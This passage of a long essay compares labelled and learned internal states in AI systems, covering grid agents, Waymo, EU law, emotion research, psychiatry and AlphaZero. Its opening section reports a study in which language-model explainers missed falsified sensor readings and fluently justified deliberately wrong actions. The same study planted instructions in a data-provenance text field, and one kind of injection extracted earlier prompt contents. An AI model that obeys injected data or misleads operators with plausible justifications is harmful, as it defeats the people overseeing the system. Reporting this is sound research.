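In the first test, adding 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten steps in a row gradually shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations, ten from each model, mentioned that anything might be wrong. At the last step, the reading was 52,780 megawatts and the true figure was 52,180. GPT-4o described the agent's action as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

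This is weaker evidence against the language models than it may appear. The shift was about 0.9% of the grid's capacity and not much larger than the agent's usual error of 403 megawatts. Each explanation covered a single step, the prompt discouraged attention to the mathematics, and the models had no independent measurement of demand. Raval and colleagues didn't try larger errors or check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught this one. But the experiment shows that an explanation can be faithful to the agent's state and still mislead an operator when that state is wrong.

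The second test used 20 wrong actions for each model. GPT-4o and Claude each produced a fluent justification for 16 of them, and Gemini did so for 19. The numbers in these explanations were correct, but the models made the wrong actions sound reasonable, for example by presenting them as cautious or as responses to the forecast.

The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action and described the choice as deliberate, which invited a justification. Some of the answers may have been true. For example, "the agent followed the forecast" can accurately explain a bad decision if the forecast was wrong.

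The definition of a wrong action is also doubtful. An action counted as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's own planner gave a better score to an action in the other direction. It isn't clear how an agent that picks the best-scoring action could meet the second condition. Raval and colleagues wrote down this definition only after the experiment, and they don't know exactly how the 20 cases were selected. The 80% to 95% range is therefore a rough sign of a problem, not a rate that would apply elsewhere.

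In the third test, they hid instructions in a text field that records where each reading came from. An attacker who controls a data source can write to this field, and the language model receives it along with the numbers. Of the five kinds of attack they tried, one worked on GPT-4o, two on Claude and four on Gemini. The kind that worked on all three models extracts information from earlier in the prompt. The comparison between models is unreliable because the paper doesn't report how many attempts each result is based on, and its table and chart differ on some results.

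These failures happened in the sensor readings, in the account of the action and in a text field that wasn't part of the state, so readable states didn't prevent them. Wilson and colleagues argued that when an active inference agent behaves oddly, the fault must be in its beliefs, preferences or model. That may well be true of the agent, but it doesn't cover software that people add to explain the agent.

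The labelled state was still useful to the researchers, who could measure the effect of the false readings in megawatts because the agent stored an explicit estimate of demand. An operator who saw only the explanation couldn't do this. The obvious remedy is to show operators the state and an independent measurement next to the explanation. Raval and colleagues suggest giving the language model a second source of demand data, but they didn't test this or any other remedy, or whether the explanations would fool a human operator. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

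### Checking a self-driving car's plans

A designer can also use labelled states only to check a plan that a learned network has already made. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has built its cars this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a model whose components pass learned vectors to one another. Training can adjust all the components together, so an error in the planned path can change how the model processes camera images. The model also produces an explicit description of the objects in the scene, their attributes and the elements of the road.

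One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare situations. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

Waymo gives three reasons for adding the explicit description. Software can use it to check for mistakes and unsafe plans while the car is driving. It makes large-scale simulation more efficient and more realistic. It also provides signals that people can verify when they evaluate or further train the system.

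For example, suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 6), or about 8.3 metres, to stop. If the scene description includes a pedestrian 12 metres ahead and the proposed path doesn't start braking until the car is 7 metres from them, software can reject the path without knowing how the network chose it. With only a learned vector, the software would have no labelled pedestrian or distance to use in this calculation.

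The check fails in the same way as the patient system with the jammed mat. If the network misses a pedestrian, the explicit scene omits the pedestrian and the check approves the path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the checking layer as an independent, hard backstop that applies physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo doesn't say there whether this layer detects objects itself or relies on the driving model's description of the scene. If it relies on that description, it can catch bad plans but not objects the model missed.

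Waymo describes the layer as an AI-based system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it isn't a simple list of rules either. An auditor would therefore have to examine the layer as well as the driver it checks.

#### The case for end-to-end driving

An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Its supporters share Sutton's preference for learning over hand-built knowledge and argue that a planner given only a list of objects can't use anything the list leaves out.

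Waymo accepts much of this. It says that older designs, with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, became impossible to maintain, and that data should determine what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". One of its examples also shows the limits of a simple scene description. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is physically clear, a check based only on positions and speeds would let the car drive past. Waymo's vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

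Waymo objects to "pure" end-to-end systems, which take in raw pixels and output steering commands, because people can't easily find out how these systems reach a decision. But engineers can train a network end to end and still have it output objects for people to inspect, much as Waymo does. That leaves a fairly narrow dispute over whether a car should also have a separate layer that can veto the network's plan.

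The veto has a drawback that Waymo doesn't discuss. If the explicit scene shows an obstacle that isn't there, the checker will reject a good path and may make the car brake unnecessarily. Unlike a hard rule, an end-to-end network can weigh weak evidence of an obstacle against its other inputs.

#### What the safety record can show

Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. The total has since passed 200 million miles. This is good evidence that a car can drive safely when learned vectors, rather than labelled states, carry much of the information between its components.

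Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't show how much the explicit checking layer contributes, because it doesn't include the same car without that layer or a rival's end-to-end system. Waymo also credits lidar and radar, detailed maps, simulation and years of driverless experience. It would be more useful to know how often the layer rejects a path and how often the rejected path would have caused harm. Engineers could estimate this in simulation by running the same situations with the layer on and off. Kasnesis and colleagues reported how often a safety rule overrode their building controller, but Waymo gives no equivalent figure in either description of its system.

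Waymo also has a commercial interest in how people see its design. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the company published its account after its cars killed pets in several incidents. A spokesperson said that the account wasn't a response to bad press and that the company wanted to explain to AI specialists how its technology differs from its competitors'.

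### What the law requires

European and American law sometimes require records and reasons, but neither requires labelled states. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For certain biometric identification systems, the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. These items describe the system's use, not its internal state. *Record Keeping*, a technical guide to the Act, confirms that the law doesn't specify what data other high-risk systems must log.

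Companies don't have to comply with Article 12 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists medical devices among these products, so a patient monitor might well fall under the later date. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

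*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If that person thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or basic rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation must answer, but it doesn't have to describe how the model works internally.

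This right has applied since 2 August 2026 under Article 113 of the EU AI Act. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the right before then.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons. A lender could meet this duty with a model whose internal state nobody can read. For example, it could rerun a refused application with lower debts. If the model then approves the application, the lender can give "debts too high for your income" as a reason that names an input and has been tested. If the lender instead asked a language model to explain the refusal, the explanation might be just as clear, but nobody would have checked it.

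## How much a fixed set of states discards

A log entry that reads "distressed, bedroom" can be true and still leave out whether the patient was grieving or in pain. Auditors can't recover that detail from the log, because the system never stored it. The amount of detail lost depends on how many states the list has, and how much the loss matters depends on whether situations that share a state call for different actions.

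### The limit of log₂ K bits

The answers to n yes/no questions can distinguish 2ⁿ states, so a system whose whole memory is one of K states carries at most log₂ K bits about its past. For the 24-state patient model, that is about 4.6 bits. The model couldn't record which of five pills the patient had taken today, even if it used its states for nothing else, because five yes/no facts have 32 combinations.

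The actual amount is usually lower than 4.6 bits, which requires all 24 states to be equally common. If the patient spends 90% of the time in one state and divides the rest evenly among the other 23, the state carries about 0.9 bits on average.

*Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (Ghahramani and Jordan, 1997) describes the same limit in hidden Markov models, which resemble the patient model without its actions. In these models, an unseen state changes from step to step and produces the observations. To represent 30 bits of history, such as whether each of 30 sensors has fired today, an ordinary hidden Markov model needs 2³⁰ states, or about a billion, and its transition table would have about 10¹⁸ entries.

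A factorial hidden Markov model describes the state by several variables, each with its own transition table, like the factored tables of the patient system. Thirty yes/no variables have 2³⁰ combinations, but their tables need only 30 × 4 = 120 entries. The state can still carry at most log₂ 2³⁰ = 30 bits, but factoring makes a very large K practical.

Exact beliefs still require a lot of computation. With 30 yes/no variables, the exact method that Ghahramani and Jordan describe takes roughly 64 billion operations per observation. The mean-field approximation, which keeps a separate belief for each variable, takes about 120 operations per pass and usually settles within ten passes.

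Another test compared how well the two kinds of model learn. The artificial data came from five variables with three values each, so an ordinary model needed 243 states, and it had only 400 observations to learn from. On new data, it did about 175 bits per observation worse than the true model, while the factorial versions did only 4 to 5 bits worse. The test favoured the factorial models because a factorial process had produced the data.

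Bach's chorale melodies are a fairer test. Ordinary models with fewer than 10 states predicted new chorales poorly, and those with more than 40 overfitted the 30 training chorales. Factorial models with up to 1,000 states showed no sign of overfitting, and the best one gave new chorales about ten times the likelihood that the best ordinary model did. The states in both kinds of model got their meaning from training, and neither kind was easy to interpret musically.

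### One label for grief and pain

Suppose 60% of the patient's episodes of distress come from grief and 40% from pain. The right response is company for grief and medicine for pain. The system scores one point for the right response and none for the wrong one.

If both conditions share the state "distressed", the system has to respond to them in the same way. Let p be the probability that it sends company. Its average score is

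0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest at p = 1, where it equals 0.6. A system with separate states for grief and pain can average 1.0. The coarse system's errors also all fall on the same episodes: whenever the patient is in pain, he gets company and no medicine.

Aliasing means giving the same state to two situations that call for different actions. If the situations occur in a 60/40 split, merging them discards about 0.97 bits, the uncertainty about which one occurred. But if the system can only call a carer, losing the same 0.97 bits doesn't reduce its performance. The number of bits lost therefore doesn't determine how much performance a system loses.

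Adding a label helps only when the system has evidence for applying it. The finer system reaches 1.0 only if it can always tell grief from pain. If its sensors identify each condition correctly 80% of the time, it scores 0.8, and at 60% it does no better than the single label.

More experience doesn't remove the loss either. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove that, in the worst case, every agent that acts through merged states incurs a loss that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The unavoidable loss from learning grows only with the square root of that number.

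Merging states can also make the transition table wrong. Suppose that in any given hour, without help, a distressed patient calms down with probability 0.5 if they are grieving and 0.1 if they are in pain. Across both groups, the probability that a patient who is still distressed calms down is 0.34 in the first hour, 0.28 in the second and 0.23 in the third, because a growing share of those patients are in pain. A table with a single entry for "distressed to calm" can't match all three numbers.

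After an hour of distress, the probability of pain has risen from 40% to about 55%, so medicine has become the better guess. A designer could therefore recover some of the loss without a new sensor by adding a yes/no factor for "distressed for more than an hour".

### When states can share a label without loss

Whether states can be merged safely depends on what they have in common. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman set out results they proved in 2006 for five kinds of merging. The value of an action is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes that action.

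| What the merged states share | Is the best plan for the merged states also best in the original problem? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action, if all later choices are the best ones | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

The problem in the last row comes from earlier decisions. It may seem surprising, because an agent that takes the best action in every state can't do better. Suppose the system can remind the patient to use his walking frame before he gets up, with a penalty of 0.1 for disturbing him. If reminded, he ends up "up and steady", which has a value of 0.9; otherwise he ends up "up and unsteady", which has a value of 0.2. In both states, the best next action is to switch on the light.

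If the designer merges them into "up" because they share a best action, the reminder and silence seem to lead to the same state. The agent sees only the reminder's penalty, so it stays silent and scores 0.2 instead of 0.8.

In other problems, merging removes most of the states with no loss. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives the example of Upworld, a grid 10 cells high and 4 wide in which the agent earns reward only at the top. The agent can move left, right or up, and moving up is always best. All cells in a row have the same action values, so merging each row into one state reduces 40 states to 10. Ten states would still be enough if the grid were a million cells wide.

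### A bound for states that are nearly alike

Exact matches are rare in practice. In one test with 100 randomly connected states, Abel and colleagues found no two with identical action values. They therefore ask how much an agent loses if it merges states that are only similar, and prove that

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the best policy, and V(s) is the expected total if the agent uses the best plan for the merged states. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the discount factor γ. The number ε is the largest difference in the value of any action between two states that share a label. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected total cannot exceed 1 / (1 − γ).

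The proof first shows that merging states can make the estimated value of an action wrong by up to ε / (1 − γ). The agent may overrate a bad action and underrate the best one by this amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε / (1 − γ). The agent may repeat the mistake at every later step, and the discounted losses then add up to at most 2ε / (1 − γ)².

For example, if γ is 0.9, a policy can earn at most 10. If the merged states' action values differ by at most ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01 / 0.1² = 2, a fifth of that maximum. If ε is 0.05, the bound is 10, which equals the maximum, so it guarantees nothing.

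The bound describes the worst case, and actual losses vary widely. Abel and colleagues used γ = 0.95, for which the bound no longer limits the loss once ε reaches 0.025. In Taxi, where an agent has to deliver passengers, they could merge some states without loss until ε was about 0.025, but beyond that performance collapsed. They explain that the agent earns no reward once merging removes a fact it needs to reach the goal. Among the 100 random states, which had many nearly optimal policies, performance fell gradually.

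The bound is also hard to apply, because ε depends on the values of actions under the best policy. The researchers solved each problem before merging states, but a designer who could solve the patient's problem exactly would have little need to simplify it. They also prove a bound for states with similar rewards and transitions, which a designer can estimate without solving the problem, but this bound is much looser. With 24 states, γ = 0.9 and differences of up to 0.01, it allows a loss of 434, although the largest possible loss is 10.

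### Why fewer states can work better

When merging leaves fewer states, each one comes up more often, so the agent learns about it sooner. These bounds leave out that benefit. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives it as a reason to prefer small maps, but adds that an agent can do arbitrarily badly if nothing limits the loss from merging.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies an agent that plays "hot and cold" on an infinite grid. After each move, the agent learns only whether it got nearer to the goal. Eight states, one for each direction of travel, are enough to find the goal in nearly the shortest time from any distance, including distances it never encountered in training. So 3 bits of state can be sufficient even when the world has infinitely many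 positions.

The agent can also have too little memory. When it trained within three steps of the goal and then started farther away, remembering one or two past moves worked much worse than remembering four.

Their theory predicts a U-shaped curve, because an agent with too few states can't represent the best policy, while one with too many encounters states in use that it hardly saw in training. Under simplifying assumptions, the part of their bound that covers unseen states is (K − 1) / (T + K − 1) for K states and T training steps. With 1,000 steps, this is 0.02 for the patient model's 24 states, but it would be 0.96 if ten more yes/no factors raised the number of states to 24,576. Factored tables can probably do better than this suggests, because the bound assumes that each combination of factor values must be learned separately.

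A designer can make some states in the list more detailed than others. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) proposes an algorithm that splits or merges regions of the state space according to how much performance it estimates they lose. In the patient system, this might mean splitting "distressed" and keeping "asleep" as a single state.

### Doubt and conditions in between

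The system can store a belief over the 24 labelled states instead of a single state. This belief contains 23 independent numbers, so it can hold far more than 4.6 bits about past readings. That addresses the limit on memory, but it doesn't solve aliasing. Even a belief that assigns probability 1 to "distressed" doesn't indicate whether to send the patient company or medicine.

A belief also can't describe a condition that is missing from the list. A belief of 0.5 in "calm" and 0.5 in "distressed" means that the patient is in one of the two states and the system rates them equally likely. It doesn't mean that he is mildly uneasy.

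Further readings should settle a doubt about whether a patient is distressed, but a mildly uneasy patient may stay mildly uneasy all afternoon. Suppose he raises his voice in half of the readings. With the likelihoods in the patient system's table A, each reading with a raised voice multiplies the odds of distress by four, and each quiet reading divides them by four.

Three more raised-voice readings than quiet ones move the model's estimated probability of distress from 0.5 to 0.98, and three more quiet readings than raised-voice ones move it from 0.5 to 0.02. If the model assumes that the patient's state rarely changes, the log may show the patient as almost certainly distressed at two o'clock and almost certainly calm at four, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

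Whether this matters depends on the available actions. Suppose the system can also play familiar music, and the responses have these values:

| Response | Calm | Mildly uneasy | Distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Play music | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Call the carer | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

For a system that has only the states "calm" and "distressed", music has an expected value of 0.4 whatever probability the system assigns to each state. The better of leaving him alone and calling the carer always has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the system never plays music, although music is by far the best response to mild unease. If music were worth 0.6 in both states, the system would choose it when unsure which state he was in, and leaving out mild unease would do less harm.

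An agent that asks "Are you all right?" whenever it is uncertain may make things worse, because it may repeatedly question a patient whose behaviour keeps bringing the agent's belief back to one half.

Designers can fix this without giving up labels. They can add "uneasy" to the list, which raises the number of states from 24 to 36, or define distress as a number from 0 to 10. A belief over that scale can have one peak at 5 for a mildly uneasy patient, or peaks at 0 and 10 for a patient who is either calm or very distressed, so the system can distinguish the two cases even though both average 5. Separate yes/no factors for grief and pain allow for a patient who has both. All of these remedies assume that people know which conditions to add, and whether human emotions divide neatly into named kinds is an empirical question.

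### What a latent vector discards

A latent vector has limits too, although they are much higher. A computer that stores 256 numbers with 16 bits each can keep at most 4,096 bits, so the vector is also one of a finite number of states. Noise lowers the usable amount. If a number and its noise both follow bell curves, the number carries

½ × log₂(1 + variance of the signal / variance of the noise)

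bits. With noise a tenth as wide as the signal, that is about 3.3 bits, or 850 for 256 independent numbers. If the noise is as wide as the signal, it is half a bit, or 128 for the whole vector.

Even 128 bits is far more than 4.6 bits, but a learned model may leave much of its capacity unused. In *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models* (2026), a report on work in progress, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues trained a network with 256 possible codes to do simple arithmetic on pictures of handwritten digits. When they decoded every code into an image, only about ten gave clear digits, and the rest were blurry or mixed several digits together. On control tasks with small inputs, the encoder often collapsed onto a few codes, which made the next state easy to predict.

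Similar pressure can hide the harm done when an encoder merges two states. Kandemir and Çelikok study agents that judge an encoder by how well it predicts its own next output, as joint-embedding predictive architectures do. Suppose such an encoder gives grief and pain the same vector. If its next output is usually that same vector, its predictions will be accurate, and the data will provide no evidence against it. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent can keep such a harmful merger indefinitely and go on losing reward. In their setting, the problem goes away if every candidate encoder has to predict the same target, future reward, because an encoder that separates grief from pain then predicts better.

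This proof covers a worst case for simplified agents, so it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 or any other real system makes such mergers. The penalty in *LeWorldModel* prevents complete collapse, but a batch of vectors can be well spread out and still lack a particular distinction.

Labelled and latent systems also differ in how easily people can find out what is missing. A nurse can check whether the 24-state list distinguishes pain from grief by reading one page. Nobody chose what the latent encoder would drop, and training left no record of it, so somebody has to train a probe to check for the same distinction. If the probe fails, the vector may lack the distinction, or the probe may have had too few examples.

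The nurse still has to think of the question, and designers rarely write down what they decided to leave out of a list. Keeping the raw sensor readings helps in both cases, though the patient loses some privacy. If a doctor later finds that some of last month's distress was pain, the designers can use those readings to train a pain detector, which they couldn't do if they had kept only the word "distressed".

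## Experience and knowledge that have no label

Splitting "distressed" into grief and pain fixes the patient system only if feelings fall into distinct kinds that can be listed. If feelings blend into one another, a longer list will still give nearly identical moments different labels. Psychologists have debated for decades whether feelings are distinct kinds, and the answer matters for any software that records a person's state as one word.

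### Kinds of feeling and degrees of feeling

Some psychologists hold that there are a few basic emotions. Paul Ekman proposed about six, including happiness, sadness, anger and surprise, drawing on experiments in which people heard a story and picked the face that matched it. James Russell, who studied how people sort and rate emotion words, instead placed every feeling on two continuous scales, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person is). On these scales, fear and anger lie close together because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

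*Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that Ekman's and Russell's theories partly describe different things. Ekman studied signals in faces, while Russell mainly studied the meanings of words, so neither result settles how many feelings people have.

For *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, Cowen and Keltner (2017) showed 2,185 short videos to 853 English-speaking Americans and asked how the videos made them feel. One group ticked whichever of 34 emotion words applied, a second rated their feelings on 14 scales such as valence and arousal, and a third chose freely from about 600 terms. To count the varieties of feeling, the researchers split the judgements in half and looked for independent patterns that appeared in both halves.

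They found 27, each close to a familiar category such as amusement or awe. The words also carried most of the information in the 14 scales, but the scales missed much of what people expressed with the words. However, the categories had no sharp boundaries. Reports shifted gradually from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust, and from calmness through aesthetic appreciation to awe.

Cowen and Keltner's later reply to critics, *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (2018), separates three questions: how many varieties of emotion there are, whether states form clusters or gradients, and whether emotion words or general scales describe them best. They answer that there are many varieties, joined by gradients and best described by emotion words. So a description of feeling can be both labelled and continuous, like the bedroom temperature.

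### Why other researchers count three, five or none

The critics had objected that the method would tend to confirm the list of words people were given. Cowen and Keltner answered that it finds structure that isn't specified in advance. That is a fair defence of the count, since the method could have returned far fewer than 27 patterns. But ticks on the 34 words can't record a feeling that none of those words fits.

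Lin and colleagues describe a study by two of their team that used the same videos as Cowen and Keltner, with 28 rating scales, and found three dimensions: valence, arousal and one they called generalizability. Much of the difference in the number of dimensions comes from how the two studies counted them. Cowen and Keltner kept any statistically reliable pattern, however little of the variation it explained, while the other study kept only the few dimensions that explained most of the variation. A reliable pattern that separates awe from nostalgia might explain only 1% of the variation in people's ratings, so it would count under the first rule but not the second.

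Both rules are defensible, as Lin and colleagues say, but they suit different purposes. A system that only has to detect whether a patient is doing badly may need little more than valence and arousal. A system that chooses between company and medicine needs the distinction that separates patients who need one from those who need the other, even if that distinction explains very little of the overall variation.

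Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, reanalysed the 2017 data and found no clear number of clusters in the word judgements, though another standard method suggested five. When they grouped the clips by the 14 scales alone, they got three clusters, one of which mixed adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. This is good evidence against tidy clusters, which Cowen and Keltner hadn't claimed.

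Azari and colleagues also report that only 41.6% of the clips fitted a single emotion category. They gave each clip its most popular word, then kept only the nine words that were the most popular choice for at least 2.9% of clips. The 41.6% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly measures how common those nine words were.

### One word for a person's state

A figure from the original study better shows what a single word loses. For three-quarters of the clips, viewers agreed on at least one category more than chance would predict, and on average 54% of them chose it. Software that recorded that word for everyone would therefore assign nearly half the viewers a word they hadn't chosen.

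Readings from the body don't obviously solve this. Azari and colleagues used data from 46 people who wore heart monitors for 14 days and named their feelings in their own words whenever their heart rhythm changed without movement. A network trained on each person's readings picked the right word from that person's three most common ones 47% of the time, which was better than chance. When a second program grouped the readings without seeing the words, the groups didn't match the words.

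For the patient system, a sensible record would replace the single word with several named scores, such as "anxiety 6, sadness 3, nostalgia 4", each with a measure of uncertainty, and leave space for the carer's description. The list of emotions would need testing, because findings from healthy adults watching short clips may not apply well to a man with dementia over a long afternoon.

### Disorders and dimensions in psychiatry

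Psychiatrists have used fixed categories on a much larger scale. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM, defines major depression as having at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 ways to have five or more of the nine symptoms, 227 include at least one of those two, so a single diagnosis covers 227 combinations. Two patients with the diagnosis can share only one symptom.

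*Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection* argues that this makes such labels a poor basis for choosing an individual's treatment, even if they are useful for testing whether a treatment works on average. *The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program* adds that patients often qualify for several disorders, that many people with real problems fit no diagnosis, and that the diagnoses have poor reliability.

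Psychiatric diagnoses are much less reliable for some disorders than for others. In the field trials for the DSM's fifth edition, two clinicians interviewed the same patients separately, and researchers scored the clinicians' agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression.

A cut-off can turn a small difference in scoring into opposite diagnoses. Suppose a diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms. If one clinician counts five and another counts four, they differ by one symptom, but only the first diagnoses depression.

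The main alternative is the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP. According to *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, it has more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, each running from normal to abnormal. Researchers group dimensions that tend to occur together into six broad spectra, with a general factor above them. A patient gets a profile of scores instead of a list of disorders, so several problems at once no longer look like several separate illnesses.

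There is decent evidence that scores of this kind measure mental illness better than yes-or-no measures do. Markon, Chmielewski and Miller pooled 58 studies in 2011 and estimated that continuous measures were about 15% more reliable and 37% better at predicting other relevant measures. But *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* finds no conclusive evidence that using HiTOP in clinics improves outcomes.

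HiTOP still requires someone to decide which symptoms to ask about, and it still discards information. *Modeling psychopathology in high-dimensional vector space* notes that HiTOP compresses many symptoms into fewer dimensions and so faces some of the same difficulties as the categories it replaces.

### The practical case for a yes or no

A doctor either prescribes a drug or doesn't, and a score of 6.3 alone doesn't determine which. Health systems in much of the world tie funding to codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), so a clinic that records only profiles of scores may not get paid. Hospitals that share records need entries that mean roughly the same thing at each hospital. Categories can also help patients. *Proposition of a transdiagnostic processual approach of emotion dysregulation* favours dimensions but accepts that a diagnosis can give suffering a meaning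 that patients easily understand.

These are strong reasons to produce a yes or no when a decision is needed, but much weaker reasons to store only that answer. Applying a threshold turns a score into a category, but the score can't be recovered from the category. Different decisions may also need different thresholds, since a free support group is worth offering at a lower level of distress than a drug with serious side effects. HiTOP's developers have built a tool that translates its profiles into ICD codes, which seems the right direction for the conversion.

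The American Psychiatric Association announced a set of proposals for the DSM in January 2026 (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). Psychiatric Times' *New Name, New Path for Psychiatry* (2026) reports that the next edition will add dimensional, contextual and biological factors.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that once an institution adopts a list, the list starts to change what people write down. One of their cases is the Nursing Interventions Classification, with which University of Iowa researchers tried to make nurses' work visible in hospital records. It included some previously unrecorded work, such as using humour with a patient. But it is hard to say which jokes count as care or how a hospital should pay for them. A more detailed list also lets managers watch nurses more closely, while work left off the list easily disappears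 from the record.

The same could happen with the patient system. If its form allows only "calm" and "distressed", carers will stop noting mild unease. Designers who later check the records for a missing category will find no evidence of one, and may conclude that two states were enough.

### Chess ideas without names

Machines can also represent things that people have no word for. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

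They started with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. A concept was a direction v in the network's latent space that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the network's internal vector along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its vector along a rejected one. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. Among the directions that met these conditions, they looked for one with few non-zero numbers, to keep irrelevant information out.

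Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters:

1. A concept had to be teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. A concept had to be new. They collected AlphaZero's internal vectors for 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from top human games, and kept a concept only if the first set could reconstruct it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of what remained.

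Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. Passing the second does not show that a concept is absent from human chess, because the filter compares how AlphaZero represents the two sets of games, not what players know. For example, one concept that passed involved a bishop move that provokes a pawn move that weakens the king's defences. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already know this trick, but AlphaZero's use of it to prepare a queen sacrifice several moves later may be new.

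Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
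| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they learned the concepts. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues checked for this with the student network, which learned less from random positions, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters because all four studied concept puzzles.

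Still, the experiment is some evidence that people can learn knowledge that has no label. The grandmasters worked from a few examples each, without a name or definition for any concept, and could afterwards explain much of what they had seen in ordinary chess language. One wrote that the bishop move "is clever as it provokes h6", the weakening pawn move. However, these were some of the best players in the world, and a carer looking at examples of an unnamed pattern in sensor readings would have much less relevant knowledge to draw on.

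### Emotion concepts in Claude

Language models learn from text full of human emotion. Representing emotions can help them predict that text, because a desperate character in a story behaves differently from a calm one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each set of stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave one vector per word, much like the distress direction that a linear probe uses.

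The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking a painkiller and asked for more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers.

The vectors differed most along an axis that matched valence, and second most along one that roughly matched arousal. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the axes correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. But together they accounted for only 41% of the variation among the vectors, so they missed most of the differences between emotions. This looks like the human findings, in which two scales capture much of the variation but far from all of it. It isn't independent evidence about human emotion, because the model learned from what people write. The researchers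 say they would expect a much simpler language tool to show a similar arrangement.

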